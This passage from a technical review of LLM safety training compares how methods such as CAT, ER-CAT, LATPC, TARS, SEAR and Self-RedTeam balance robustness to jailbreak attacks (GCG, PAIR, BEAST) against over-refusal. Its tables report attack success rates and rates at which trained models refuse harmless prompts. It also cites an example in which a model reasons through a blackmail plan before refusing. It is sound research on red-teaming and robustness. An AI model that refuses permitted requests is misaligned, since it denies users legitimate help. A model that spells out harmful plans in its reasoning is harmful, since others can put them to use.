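| Qwen2.5-7B | Safe replies to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Answers OR-Bench look-alikes | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safe replies to harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

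The contrastive stage raised compliance on OR-Bench by 11 to 37 points with little or no loss of safety. XSTest results also improved, but the training data included those prompts, so OR-Bench is the better evidence.

Adding the look-alikes to the data helped surprisingly little. The larger Qwen model still refused 26% of the XSTest prompts, even though it had just trained on them. This seems to conflict with Xue and colleagues' success with 248 prompts. The reason is probably dilution, since Lu and colleagues had only one look-alike for every four harmful prompts and mixed both into 20,000 ordinary examples. Gupta and colleagues used one look-alike for each harmful prompt. The XSTest prompts were also written independently of Lu and colleagues' harmful data, whereas Xue and colleagues derived each benign prompt from a harmful one.

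Contrastive refinement also reduces utility. For the two larger models, GPT-4o-mini preferred the refined model's replies to the baseline's only about 46% of the time. Llama 3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%. The refinement stage includes a loss meant to preserve general ability, but its weight is only 0.001, so a stronger utility loss might avoid some of this damage.

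It is also unclear whether the benefit would remain after adversarial training. Lu and colleagues' safety tests contain no attacks optimised against the trained model. Separating harmful from harmless prompts might make an attack on activations easier, because ReFAT's perturbation moves a harmful prompt along the average difference between the two groups, and the contrastive stage makes that difference more pronounced. Training against such perturbations afterwards could remove this weakness, but it could also bring back some of the refusals that the contrastive stage removed.

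## Choosing the balancing weight

The balancing weight α nominally sets how much the refusal loss counts relative to the utility loss. With α = 0.5, one unit of refusal loss should count half as much as one unit of utility loss. In practice, the relative weight also depends on how many examples of each kind a batch contains, how long the replies are, and how the code averages over them. For CAT's published settings, these details could change the relative weight by a factor of 224.

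### The effective weight

CAT gives the toward term a weight of 0.5, the away term 0.5 and the utility loss 1. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute these weights to R2D2, although R2D2's published objective has none. Each batch of 64 has seven benign examples for every harmful one, which makes 56 benign and 8 harmful. Suppose the fixed refusal takes 8 tokens, counting an end marker, and every benign answer takes 256. (CAT cuts off whole sequences at 256 tokens, so real answers are shorter.)

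The table compares the total weight on the utility loss with the total weight on the toward term. The last column gives the α that would produce the same ratio in code that averages each term over its own tokens.

| How the code combines the losses | Utility loss | Toward term | Ratio | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages each term over its own tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Averages over all examples in the batch | 56 × 1 | 8 × 0.5 | 14 to 1 | 0.07 |
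| Sums over the tokens of a reply, then averages each term over its own examples | 256 × 1 | 8 × 0.5 | 64 to 1 | 0.016 |
| Averages over all tokens in the batch | 56 × 256 × 1 | 8 × 8 × 0.5 | 448 to 1 | 0.002 |

The formula in the CAT paper averages over each dataset separately. If the code does the same, the ratio is 2 to 1 when a reply's loss is averaged over its tokens, or 64 to 1 when it is summed. Read literally, the formula gives 64 to 1, because the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens. The paper doesn't state whether the code averages or sums, so anyone who wants to copy its α has to check the released code.

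Reply length also affects the balance within the refusal loss. When the code sums token losses, a 20-token harmful reply has 2.5 times the total weight of an 8-token refusal, even though the terms that push the model away from the harmful reply and toward the refusal both have a coefficient of 0.5.

Many changes to a training setup therefore change α unintentionally. If the code sums the loss over tokens, doubling the length of benign answers doubles the weight of the utility loss, and replacing an 8-token refusal with an 80-token explanation multiplies the weight of the toward term by ten. An experiment that compares refusal wordings of different lengths would then also vary α.

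The ratio of the weights still differs from the ratio of the two losses' influence on the model. A well-trained model already predicts most benign answers about as well as it can, so their gradients are small on average and point in many directions. All the harmful examples in CAT have the same refusal as their target, so their gradients mostly add up. Even at 448 to 1, the refusal loss could have more influence at the start of training. Its gradient shrinks as refusals become likely, and given enough updates the model settles where the two weighted gradients cancel, at a point determined by the ratio.

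### The share of refusals in the data

Adding refusals to the training data has much the same effect as raising α. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied the share of refusals when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no attack in the training loop. They paired 394 reworded harmful requests with the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that" and mixed them with about 900 to 19,300 ordinary conversations. They then tested the models on rewordings of 50 other harmful requests, with 20 attempts at each, and on 100 borderline benign prompts about similar topics.

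| Refusals in the data | Benign examples per refusal | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 49 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 19 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 9 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0% | 61% |

Almost all the useful range lies between 2% and 5% refusals. Above 5%, the ASR cannot fall any further, and over-refusal nearly triples. The models trained with 10% and 30% refusals are not on the Pareto frontier, because the 5% model is at least as robust and refuses far fewer benign prompts. Too high a weight can therefore make a model much less helpful without making it more robust.

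The model also needed strikingly little refusal data. Refusals made up 2% of the examples and, because they are short, probably well under 1% of the reply tokens, yet they cut the ASR by two thirds. CAT's mix is 12.5% refusals, which is equivalent to about 7% with half weight on the toward term and averaging over all examples. The comparison is rough, since GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to learn to refuse one family of rewordings, while a model trained with CAT has to handle a new attack at every update.

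The experiment changed the share of refusals and the amount of benign data together. The number of refusals stayed at 394, so the 2% model trained on about 21 times as many benign conversations as the 30% model. Some of its lower over-refusal may come from seeing more varied benign prompts or from training for longer. Keeping the data fixed and changing only the weight on the refusals would separate these effects.

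Andriushchenko and Flammarion write that the 2% model improves the frontier, because Llama-3-8B has both a higher ASR (27%) and more over-refusal (19%). The comparison favors the fine-tuned model because it had trained on this kind of rewording, and nothing suggests that Llama 3 had.

### Choosing by sweep

The simplest way to choose α is to train at several values and compare the finished models. Because α acts as a ratio, the values should differ by a roughly constant factor, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each model then needs its own attacks, since the best suffix against one may not be the best against another. Plotting ASR against over-refusal shows which models are on the frontier. The choice among them can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the model with the lowest ASR among those that refuse at most 10% of benign prompts.

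The weight has to be chosen on validation prompts, with the test prompts kept for evaluating the chosen model, because picking the best of several noisy results makes the chosen model look better than it is. With 40 requests and a true ASR of 10%, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. If five models were equally robust, the one with the lowest measured ASR would look about 5 points better than it is.

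Evaluating the models can take far longer than training them. Fu and Wang needed 16 minutes for a CAT run, so training with five values of α and three random seeds each would take about four hours. Running full GCG attacks on the 15 models, with 100 validation prompts each and 20 minutes per prompt, would take 500 hours. A faster attack on embeddings could screen out the weakest models first, but it would favour models trained against the same attack.

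This may be one reason why researchers often take their weights from earlier papers. Fu and Wang took CAT's α of 0.5 from Xhonneux and colleagues, who cite R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues varied only the perturbation radius and CAPO's β in their own sweep. They expect better settings alone to improve their methods' results considerably. If they are right, many comparisons between methods partly reflect how well each group tuned its settings.

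*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tests a range of weights on a related problem, training a small classifier to find malicious instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads. The loss has weight α on documents that an attacker has altered and 1 − α on the originals, so an α of 0.8 corresponds to 4 in the convention used here. Liu et al. report that varying α gives a smooth trade-off, often with considerably better security for a moderate loss of usefulness. The trade-off differed significantly between application domains, which suggests that one value of α will not suit every use.

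An extreme α is less risky in their task than in training a chat model to refuse. An altered document still contains harmless sentences with the correct labels, so even at α = 1 the classifier learns that some text is benign. A chat model trained only on harmful prompts sees no harmless examples.

### What a weighted sum can miss

Even a very fine sweep may not reach every model on the frontier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training could produce three models.

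| Model | Refusal loss | Utility loss | Total at α = 0.5 | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 7 |
| B, intermediate | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 7 | 10.5 |
| C, permissive | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 11 |

None of the three models beats another on both losses, so all are on the frontier. But B never has the lowest total loss, because it beats A only when α is below 0.6 and beats C only when α is above 1.67. As α rises past 1, the best model switches from C to A.

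All combinations of refusal loss and utility loss with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and α sets its slope. Minimising the total moves the line towards lower losses until it only just touches the set of achievable models. The line can touch the frontier where it bulges towards lower losses, but not in a dent between bulges. B is in a dent, so no choice of α makes it the minimum.

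Serving A and C at random, half the time each, would give an average of 3 on both losses, which is better than B on each. B is still worth considering against jailbreaks, because an attacker could resend the same request until C answered it. For many other problems, the better averages would be enough to rule B out.

In practice, a dent would show up as a jump from a weakly defended model to an over-cautious one during a sweep over α, however closely the values are spaced. The same jump could occur because training stops before it reaches the minimum, or reaches a different minimum with another random seed. ASR and over-refusal also depend non-linearly on the losses, so a dent in their plot doesn't prove that there is one in the plot of the losses.

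### Schedules

The weight doesn't have to stay the same during training. In Circuit Breakers, the weight on harmful text falls as the weight on benign text rises. At step $t$ of $T$, their ratio, which plays the role of α, is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1 - t/2T}{t/2T} = \frac{2T - t}{t}$$

The ratio of the refusal loss's weight to the utility loss's weight is 19 after a tenth of the training, 3 at the halfway point and 1 at the end. The model therefore first changes its behaviour on harmful text with little constraint from the utility loss, and training on benign data then repairs some of the damage.

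Fine-tuning usually stops long before convergence, so the earlier ratios and the learning rate affect the result. At convergence, only the final ratio would matter. Averaged over all steps of the Circuit Breakers schedule, the two weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. Combining this schedule with CAT's learning rate, which falls to almost zero along a cosine curve, would raise the ratio to about 5.7 to 1, because the weight on the benign data would be largest when the updates were smallest.

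### Limiting the damage to utility

A schedule follows the same course whether the model is refusing everything or nothing. A constraint responds to what is happening. Instead of choosing α, the developer chooses how much utility loss is acceptable:

$$\min_\theta \; R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta) \le U_0 + \tau$$

Here $R$ is the refusal loss, $U$ the utility loss, $U_0$ its value before training and $\tau$ the tolerance. Training minimises $R(\theta) + \mu\,U(\theta)$, where the multiplier $\mu$ is the current weight on the utility loss. After each update to the model, the multiplier changes too:

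$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + s\,[\,U(\theta) - U_0 - \tau\,]\big)$$

Suppose the baseline is 1.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the step size $s$ is 0.5. If the current utility loss is 1.35, it exceeds the limit of 1.25 by 0.10, so the multiplier rises by 0.05, from 2.00 to 2.05. This is equivalent to lowering α from 0.50 to 0.49. If the loss later falls to 1.21, the multiplier falls by 0.02 and the relative weight of the refusal loss increases again.

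The main advantage of a tolerance is that it means the same thing regardless of how many harmful examples a batch contains or how long the refusals are. If the effective weight on the refusal loss is too high, the utility loss exceeds its limit and the multiplier rises to compensate. The developer still has to choose the multiplier's step size. A very small step delays the correction, while a large one makes the balance swing back and forth in response to noise in the measured loss. Measuring the utility loss over several batches reduces that noise.

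A limit on the average loss can also miss a large rise in over-refusal. Suppose benign answers have 200 tokens and the loss is averaged over tokens. If the model made the correct first token of every benign answer 90 times less likely, the loss on that token would rise by 4.5, but the average would rise by only 0.0225. The loss would stay within the tolerance of 0.05 while the model began refusing almost every prompt. This is a realistic danger because refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens. A separate limit on the loss of those tokens would prevent much of this problem. Another option is to update the multiplier using the measured over-refusal rate. The rate has no useful gradient, but the multiplier update requires only its value, and the model can still learn from the utility loss.

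A multiplier doesn't automatically solve the problem of the dent either. With a utility limit of 3.5 in the three-model example, B is the right choice, since A exceeds the limit and C has a higher refusal loss. But when $\mu$ is below 1, training selects A, which exceeds the limit, so $\mu$ rises. When $\mu$ is above 1, training selects C, which is well within the limit, so $\mu$ falls again. Training therefore alternates between A and C and never settles on B. A squared penalty avoids this. If the objective is the refusal loss plus twice the square of any excess over the limit, B has the lowest total, at 3.5, compared with 5.5 for A and 5 for C.

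WARDEN uses a multiplier in adversarial training to limit how unevenly it weights harmful examples, not to protect utility. CAT keeps its loss weights fixed throughout training.

### ER-CAT and the change of weight

Fu and Wang modify CAT by adding a penalty, with weight β, on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values. They report a better trade-off for this version, ER-CAT, than for CAT. But they also lowered the weight α from 0.5 to 0.1, which may explain part of the gain.

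The table gives the average ASR over the six attacks. The win rate measures helpfulness, so higher is better. It is the share of replies that a larger model rates above those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length.

| Model | ASR, CAT | ASR, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
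| Llama-2-7B | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT does not beat CAT on both measures for any of the six models. On Llama 3.1 and Gemma it is worse on both, though only slightly on Gemma. Fu and Wang's claim is based on the other four models, where one measure improves much more than the other worsens.

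For Vicuna and Mistral, a lower α alone could explain the result, without the penalty. Both models became more helpful and slightly less robust, as they should with a lower weight on the refusal loss. CAT had cut Vicuna's win rate by more than half and Mistral's by more than four fifths, so its α was probably too high for these models, much as the larger shares of refusals were for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When α is too high, lowering it can recover a lot of helpfulness with only a small loss of robustness, so the large gain in helpfulness isn't surprising.

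Llama 2 and Qwen changed in the opposite direction, becoming clearly more robust and slightly less helpful, which a lower α would not explain. These two models are the best evidence that the penalty helps. On Llama 3.1, helpfulness fell by 16 points despite the lower α, so the penalty itself may also reduce helpfulness.

Separating the effects of the two changes would require running CAT with α = 0.1, or equivalently ER-CAT with β = 0, but the paper reports neither. Fu and Wang's main experiments fix the perturbation radius at 0.05, but an appendix varies it from 0 to 0.1 on Vicuna and Qwen. On Vicuna, CAT's helpfulness fell rapidly as the radius grew and ER-CAT's did not, at similar robustness. CAT was also more sensitive to the radius on Qwen. The penalty may explain these differences, but ER-CAT also gives the refusal loss a fifth of the weight that CAT does, so a stronger attack should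 disturb the model less even without the penalty.

### Why β seemed not to matter

If the penalty were responsible for the gains, changing its weight should change the results. Fu and Wang tested six values of the weight, β, on two models, using GCG and BEAST, which are both attacks that append a suffix.

| β | Vicuna, win rate | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, BEAST | Qwen, win rate | Qwen, GCG | Qwen, BEAST |
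|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59.0% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 74.6% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.4 | 57.2% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 74.5% | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.1% | 16.4% | 16.2% | 74.1% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.6 | 70.3% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 65.9% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| 0.8 | 68.3% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 68.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| 1.0 | 59.7% | 16.2% | 14.4% | 72.2% | 18.8% | 18.0% |

They conclude that β makes little difference. It would be more accurate to say that the results show no consistent trend. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate jumps from 16.4% to 30% and back to 17% as β goes from 0.5 to 0.8. A smooth effect of β is unlikely to produce such a spike, so it probably reflects variation between training runs. The most helpful Vicuna model is also the least robust, and the least helpful is the most robust, as if chance were moving the model along the frontier. (For Qwen at β = 0.5, the main results give BEAST's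 success rate as 15.4%, not 10.4%.)

If runs vary this much, some of the differences between CAT and ER-CAT may also be due to chance. Another of Fu and Wang's tests suggests this too. They relaxed CAT's loss cut-offs to preserve helpfulness, but Llama 3.1's win rate fell from 52.5% to 45.7%.

Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, hides the effect of β by normalising gradients. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Doubling the whole loss doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the step stays the same. But doubling β doubles only one term of the loss, which can change the direction of the step.

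For example, the CAT loss could have a constant gradient of −1 on one entry of the embedding matrix. If the total gradient on that entry is also constant, AdamW's step is almost the same size however large the gradient is, and only the gradient's sign matters.

| Penalty's gradient before multiplying by β | Total at β = 0.2 | Total at β = 1 | Effect of raising β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.94 | −0.7 | none |
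| 3 | −0.4 | 2 | reverses the step |
| 30 | 5 | 29 | none |

Normalisation can therefore mask the effect of β, but only where one part of the loss dominates. If the CAT loss dominates almost everywhere, the penalty does very little and ER-CAT is close to CAT with a lower α. If the penalty dominates, it controls the embedding matrix at every β in the table. Fu and Wang found that ER-CAT narrowed the spread of singular values more than CAT did, so the penalty had some effect, though they note that the reduction may have been too small.

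The penalty also acts only on the embedding matrix, while training changes the attention layers too, so β has no direct effect on the attention weights for AdamW to cancel out. With 60 updates at a learning rate of 0.0002, AdamW can move each trained weight by only about 0.012 in total, which limits how far the embeddings can change at any β. Testing several seeds, a run without the penalty, and values of β spread over a factor of a thousand would show which explanation is right.

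AdamW does not cancel the effect of α, because α changes the refusal loss relative to the utility loss. Some papers use the weights α and 1 − α instead of the α and 1 used here. Converting between the two is safe with AdamW, because it only multiplies both losses by a common factor. With plain gradient descent, the conversion would change the size of each step.

### Correcting the balance after training

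A developer can also accept an over-cautious model and adjust it afterwards. LATPC, a method from *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to refuse while an attack removes its refusal signal, much as ReFAT does, but it perturbs only the 30% of activation dimensions in which harmful and harmless prompts differ most consistently. It then corrects the model's over-caution while the model is in use.

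For each layer, Yi and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell ordinary harmless prompts from harmless prompts that look harmful. If $h$ is the activation of a new prompt, the classifier gives the probability that it belongs to the look-alikes as $P = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When $P$ exceeds a small threshold $P_0$, the method moves the activation just far enough to bring the probability down to $P_0$:

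$$h' = h + \delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - w \cdot h - b}{\|w\|}$$

For example, let $w = (2, 0)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (1, 1)$, so that $P$ is 0.88. With $P_0 = 0.1$, $\delta$ is −2.1 and the new activation is $(-1.1, 1)$. The shift changes the activation only along the direction that the classifier uses.

The table shows the effect on three models. The over-refusal rates come from 130 look-alike prompts, and the ASR is for an adaptive attack that builds prompt templates by random search.

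| Model | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, training only | Over-refusal, with correction | ASR, training only | ASR, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |

The correction reduced over-refusal on all three models, but over-refusal remained at two to nearly four times its original level. On Mistral, the correction also raised the ASR from 10.7% to 26.4%, making the model more helpful but less robust, as a lower α might have done.

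Robustness falls because the classifier learns to separate look-alikes from ordinary prompts without being trained on any harmful ones. Yi and colleagues write that the correction applies only to harmless prompts that the model has mistaken for harmful ones, but the rule checks only whether $P$ exceeds $P_0$. Their plots show that after training, look-alikes lie between harmless and harmful prompts. A harmful prompt is therefore likely to exceed the threshold by even more, in which case the correction moves it towards the harmless prompts too, which is very similar to the attack that the training was meant to resist.

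The result for Llama 3 is much harder to explain, because a correction meant to reduce refusals lowered the ASR by 54 points. Yi and colleagues count this as a gain in safety but give no mechanism. The drop may be partly an error. An appendix comparing several ways of judging answers matches the LATPC results for Llama 3 in most columns, but it gives 30.8% rather than 13.8% for the adaptive attack on the same benchmark. The over-refusal rate of 36.2% is also uncertain, since the main results give 26.2%. On AdvBench, the adaptive attack still succeeded 63% of the time against the corrected model.

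The case for LATPC depends on the Llama 3 figures. LATPC's training alone left the model with a higher ASR and more over-refusal than the targeted version of latent adversarial training, which had an ASR of 12.9% and an over-refusal rate of 44.6%. With the correction, LATPC had about the same ASR as that method on this attack and refused fewer look-alikes. Its advantage in over-refusal therefore comes entirely from the correction.

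Another weakness of the correction is that the look-alikes for the classifier and for the over-refusal test both come from OR-Bench. Yi and colleagues kept the classifier's prompts separate from the adversarial training data, but they do not mention keeping them separate from the test prompts. Even without overlap, the correction may work less well on look-alikes from another source.

The threshold $P_0$ is still attractive as a control because changing it requires no retraining. A developer could train one robust model, sweep $P_0$ on validation data, and use different values for different applications. A fair test would require attacking the model again at each value, with the correction switched on.

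## Reinforcement learning: the balance between two rewards

CAT and similar methods train the model on fixed texts, such as a refusal or a good answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The two losses become two rewards, one for safe replies to harmful prompts (including attacked ones) and one for helpful replies to benign prompts.

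### The prompt mix as the weight

If a share $\lambda$ of the training prompts is harmful, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \lambda\, w_s\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_h}[r_s] + (1-\lambda)\, w_u\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \in D_u}[r_u]$$

where $r_s$ is the safety reward, $r_u$ the helpfulness reward, and $w_s$ and $w_u$ their scales. The balancing weight is therefore $\alpha = \lambda w_s / \big((1-\lambda) w_u\big)$.

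Suppose a good reply earns 1, a bad one earns 0, and both reward scales are 1. One model refuses every prompt. Another replies safely to 80% of harmful prompts and helpfully to 90% of benign ones.

| Model | Average reward, 90% harmful prompts | Average reward, 50% harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Distinguishes imperfectly | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The model that refuses everything earns more reward than the other model on the harmful-heavy mix, but much less on the even one. The two earn equal reward when 82% of the prompts are harmful, and doubling the helpfulness reward raises that share to 90%. A model that made no mistakes would earn more than blanket refusal on any mix with some benign prompts, but blanket refusal is much easier to learn.

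The reward scales do not always matter. Many of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes $G$ replies to each prompt and training compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of reply $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over the prompt's $G$ replies, and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model answers a benign prompt helpfully seven times and refuses once, the refusal has an advantage of −2.65 and each answer has an advantage of +0.38. Doubling the reward changes neither number, because the standard deviation doubles too. When each prompt has only one reward, the scales of the two rewards therefore don't affect the balance, which depends mostly on the mix of prompts.

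If the model refuses in all eight responses to a prompt and every refusal scores 0, all the advantages are zero. The model then learns nothing from that prompt, so complete over-refusal is hard to undo. A finer helpfulness score would still distinguish a curt refusal from a more useful one.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, varied the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Their method, TARS, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason before it answers. On harmful prompts, the reward is lower when OpenAI's Moderation API rates the answer as more harmful. On harmless prompts, a general reward model scores the answer's helpfulness.

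With training on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon levelled off, the replies became much shorter, and the model refused harmless prompts too. The safety reward gives full marks even to blank or irrelevant replies, so it did not encourage better ones. In tests of five mixes of 2,000 prompts, ranging from 10% to 90% harmful, a larger harmful share made the model more robust on average against four jailbreak attacks, but also led to more refusals and shorter reasoning. Including harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones reduced refusals without reducing safety.

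The mix had little effect when TARS used supervised fine-tuning or DPO instead of RL. It mattered much more in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, perhaps because every harmful prompt there had a refusal as its target. The supervised version of TARS copied the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model that did not always refuse.

TARS is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Some of its harmful prompts come from an attack on the model, but Kim and colleagues ran this attack before RL began and did not update it.

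### Competing rewards within one reply

Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that a model's reasoning often just justifies a decision the model has already made, when it should help the model tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one that resembles it. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The reasoning mostly stayed harmless, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to as well.

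Their method, SEAR, rewards harmful reasoning and safe answers at the same time. For a reply to a harmful prompt with reasoning $z$ and final answer $y$, the rewards are

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(\max M(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - \max M(y)$$

Here $M$ is the list of harm scores from the Moderation API, one for each category of harm. The reward is higher if the model's reasoning explores how to carry out the request, up to a cap of 0.3, and if its answer contains nothing harmful. Exploring the harmful interpretation is meant to help the model judge whether a prompt has one. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a helpfulness score from the Skywork reward model and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the reply is a refusal.

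The training data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Most of the harmless ones are general instructions from UltraFeedback. The other 10% come from OR-Bench and look harmful but aren't, so such prompts make up only 5% of the training data. Training starts from the pre-RL checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-parameter TARS model.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole reply. The answers quickly became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. When Kim and Kumar skipped replies whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted.

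Adding the two rewards together can favour unexploratory reasoning. For example, if reply A has a reasoning reward of 0.3 and an answer reward of 0.6, and reply B has 0 and 1, B has the higher total, so training favours all of B, including its unexploratory reasoning. SEAR instead computes separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, so training favours A's reasoning and B's answer. With this change, the reasoning became moderately more harmful while the answers stayed safe.

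The table compares SEAR with two versions that use the same data and starting model. The combined score is the quadratic mean of the defence rate and the compliance rate. The defence rate is averaged over PAIR and GCG attacks on HarmBench prompts, and the compliance rate is averaged over harmless prompts that look harmful, from XSTest, Fortress and False-Reject. The last two columns show how safe the answer is after an attacker has written the first sentences of the reasoning.

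| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score | Answer safety, ClearHarm | Answer safety, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Sum of both rewards | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Answer reward only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |

SEAR also scored higher than a TARS model with 7 billion parameters (0.909). But a quadratic mean is a poor measure of balance, because it favours uneven results. A model that refuses everything would score 0.707, slightly more than one with a defence rate and a compliance rate of 70% each. SEAR's score still implies that both its rates are at least 85%, since a lower value for either would require the other to exceed 100%. The score does not show how much of the gain over the other versions came from fewer refusals.

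The gap between SEAR and the summed reward is small, especially when an attacker writes the start of the reasoning. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs for each version, which reduces noise but leaves only one model per version to compare. They also used the Moderation API both to supply the training reward and to measure answer safety in the last two columns.

SEAR's reasoning can be dangerous even when its answer is safe. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the model works through a plan for blackmail before refusing to help. A product that showed users the reasoning would need another safeguard.

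### Training the attacker too

In self-play, the attacker is also a language model, and it learns alongside the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model rewrites a prompt as the attacker, then answers the rewritten version as the defender. A classifier then judges whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

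The defender gains or loses $r_{\text{harm}}$ depending on whether its reply is harmless, and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. With both set to 1, its reward is

| Defender's reply | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | +2 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

The attacker receives the opposite of the defender's reward, plus a bonus for preserving the original prompt's intent. It also rewrites benign prompts to look harmful, and is rewarded if the defender refuses them. Unlike CAT's attack, self-play therefore searches for over-refusal as well as jailbreaks.

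Half the original prompts are harmful and half benign, and the attacker rewrites half of each kind. Even so, the rewards favour caution. On a harmful prompt, refusing earns 4 more than a harmful answer, but on a benign prompt, answering earns only 2 more than refusing. For a choice between refusing and complying, this gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \cdot \frac{r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}}{r_{\text{refusal}}}$$

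which is 2 for an even mix and equal rewards. The scales matter here because Liu and colleagues normalise advantages over a whole batch. GRPO would cancel the difference by normalising each prompt separately.

The table gives results before and after training with a utility loss. The ASR is measured on harmful WildJailbreak prompts written in jailbreak style, and the win rate is measured on AlpacaEval, which compares the model's answers with GPT-4o's.

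| Model | ASR | Answers jailbreak-style benign prompts | Answers XSTest | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% | 24.7% → 21.4% |

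Over-refusal barely changed, but the models were far from robust. PAIR's success rate on the three Qwen models fell by between 39% and 51%. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time.

The refusal reward did not preserve answer quality. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play without the utility loss reduced the win rate from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues restored it by adding a cross-entropy loss on the original model's answers to benign prompts. This utility loss also raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 27.2% to 37.2%, so there was again a trade-off between answer quality and resistance to jailbreaks.

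Most of the lost quality seems to come from the hidden reasoning that both roles write before each turn. Without this reasoning, self-play kept a win rate of 37.7% and an ASR of 30.8%, with no utility loss. But on Llama 3.1, leaving it out reduced compliance with jailbreak-style benign prompts from 93.6% with the full method to 52.8%.

Training the attacker also helped. When Liu and colleagues trained the defender on fixed attacks, with the same utility loss, the ASR on the 14-billion-parameter model was 50.5%, compared with 37.2% with self-play. But self-play gave no benefit on a set of older hand-written jailbreaks (10.4% with fixed attacks and 10.6% with self-play).

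In their comparison with other defences, latent adversarial training reduced Llama 3.1's compliance on XSTest from 92.4% to 0.4%. A drop this large suggests that the settings were unsuitable, especially since Sheshadri and colleagues reported almost no loss of chat quality on Llama 3.

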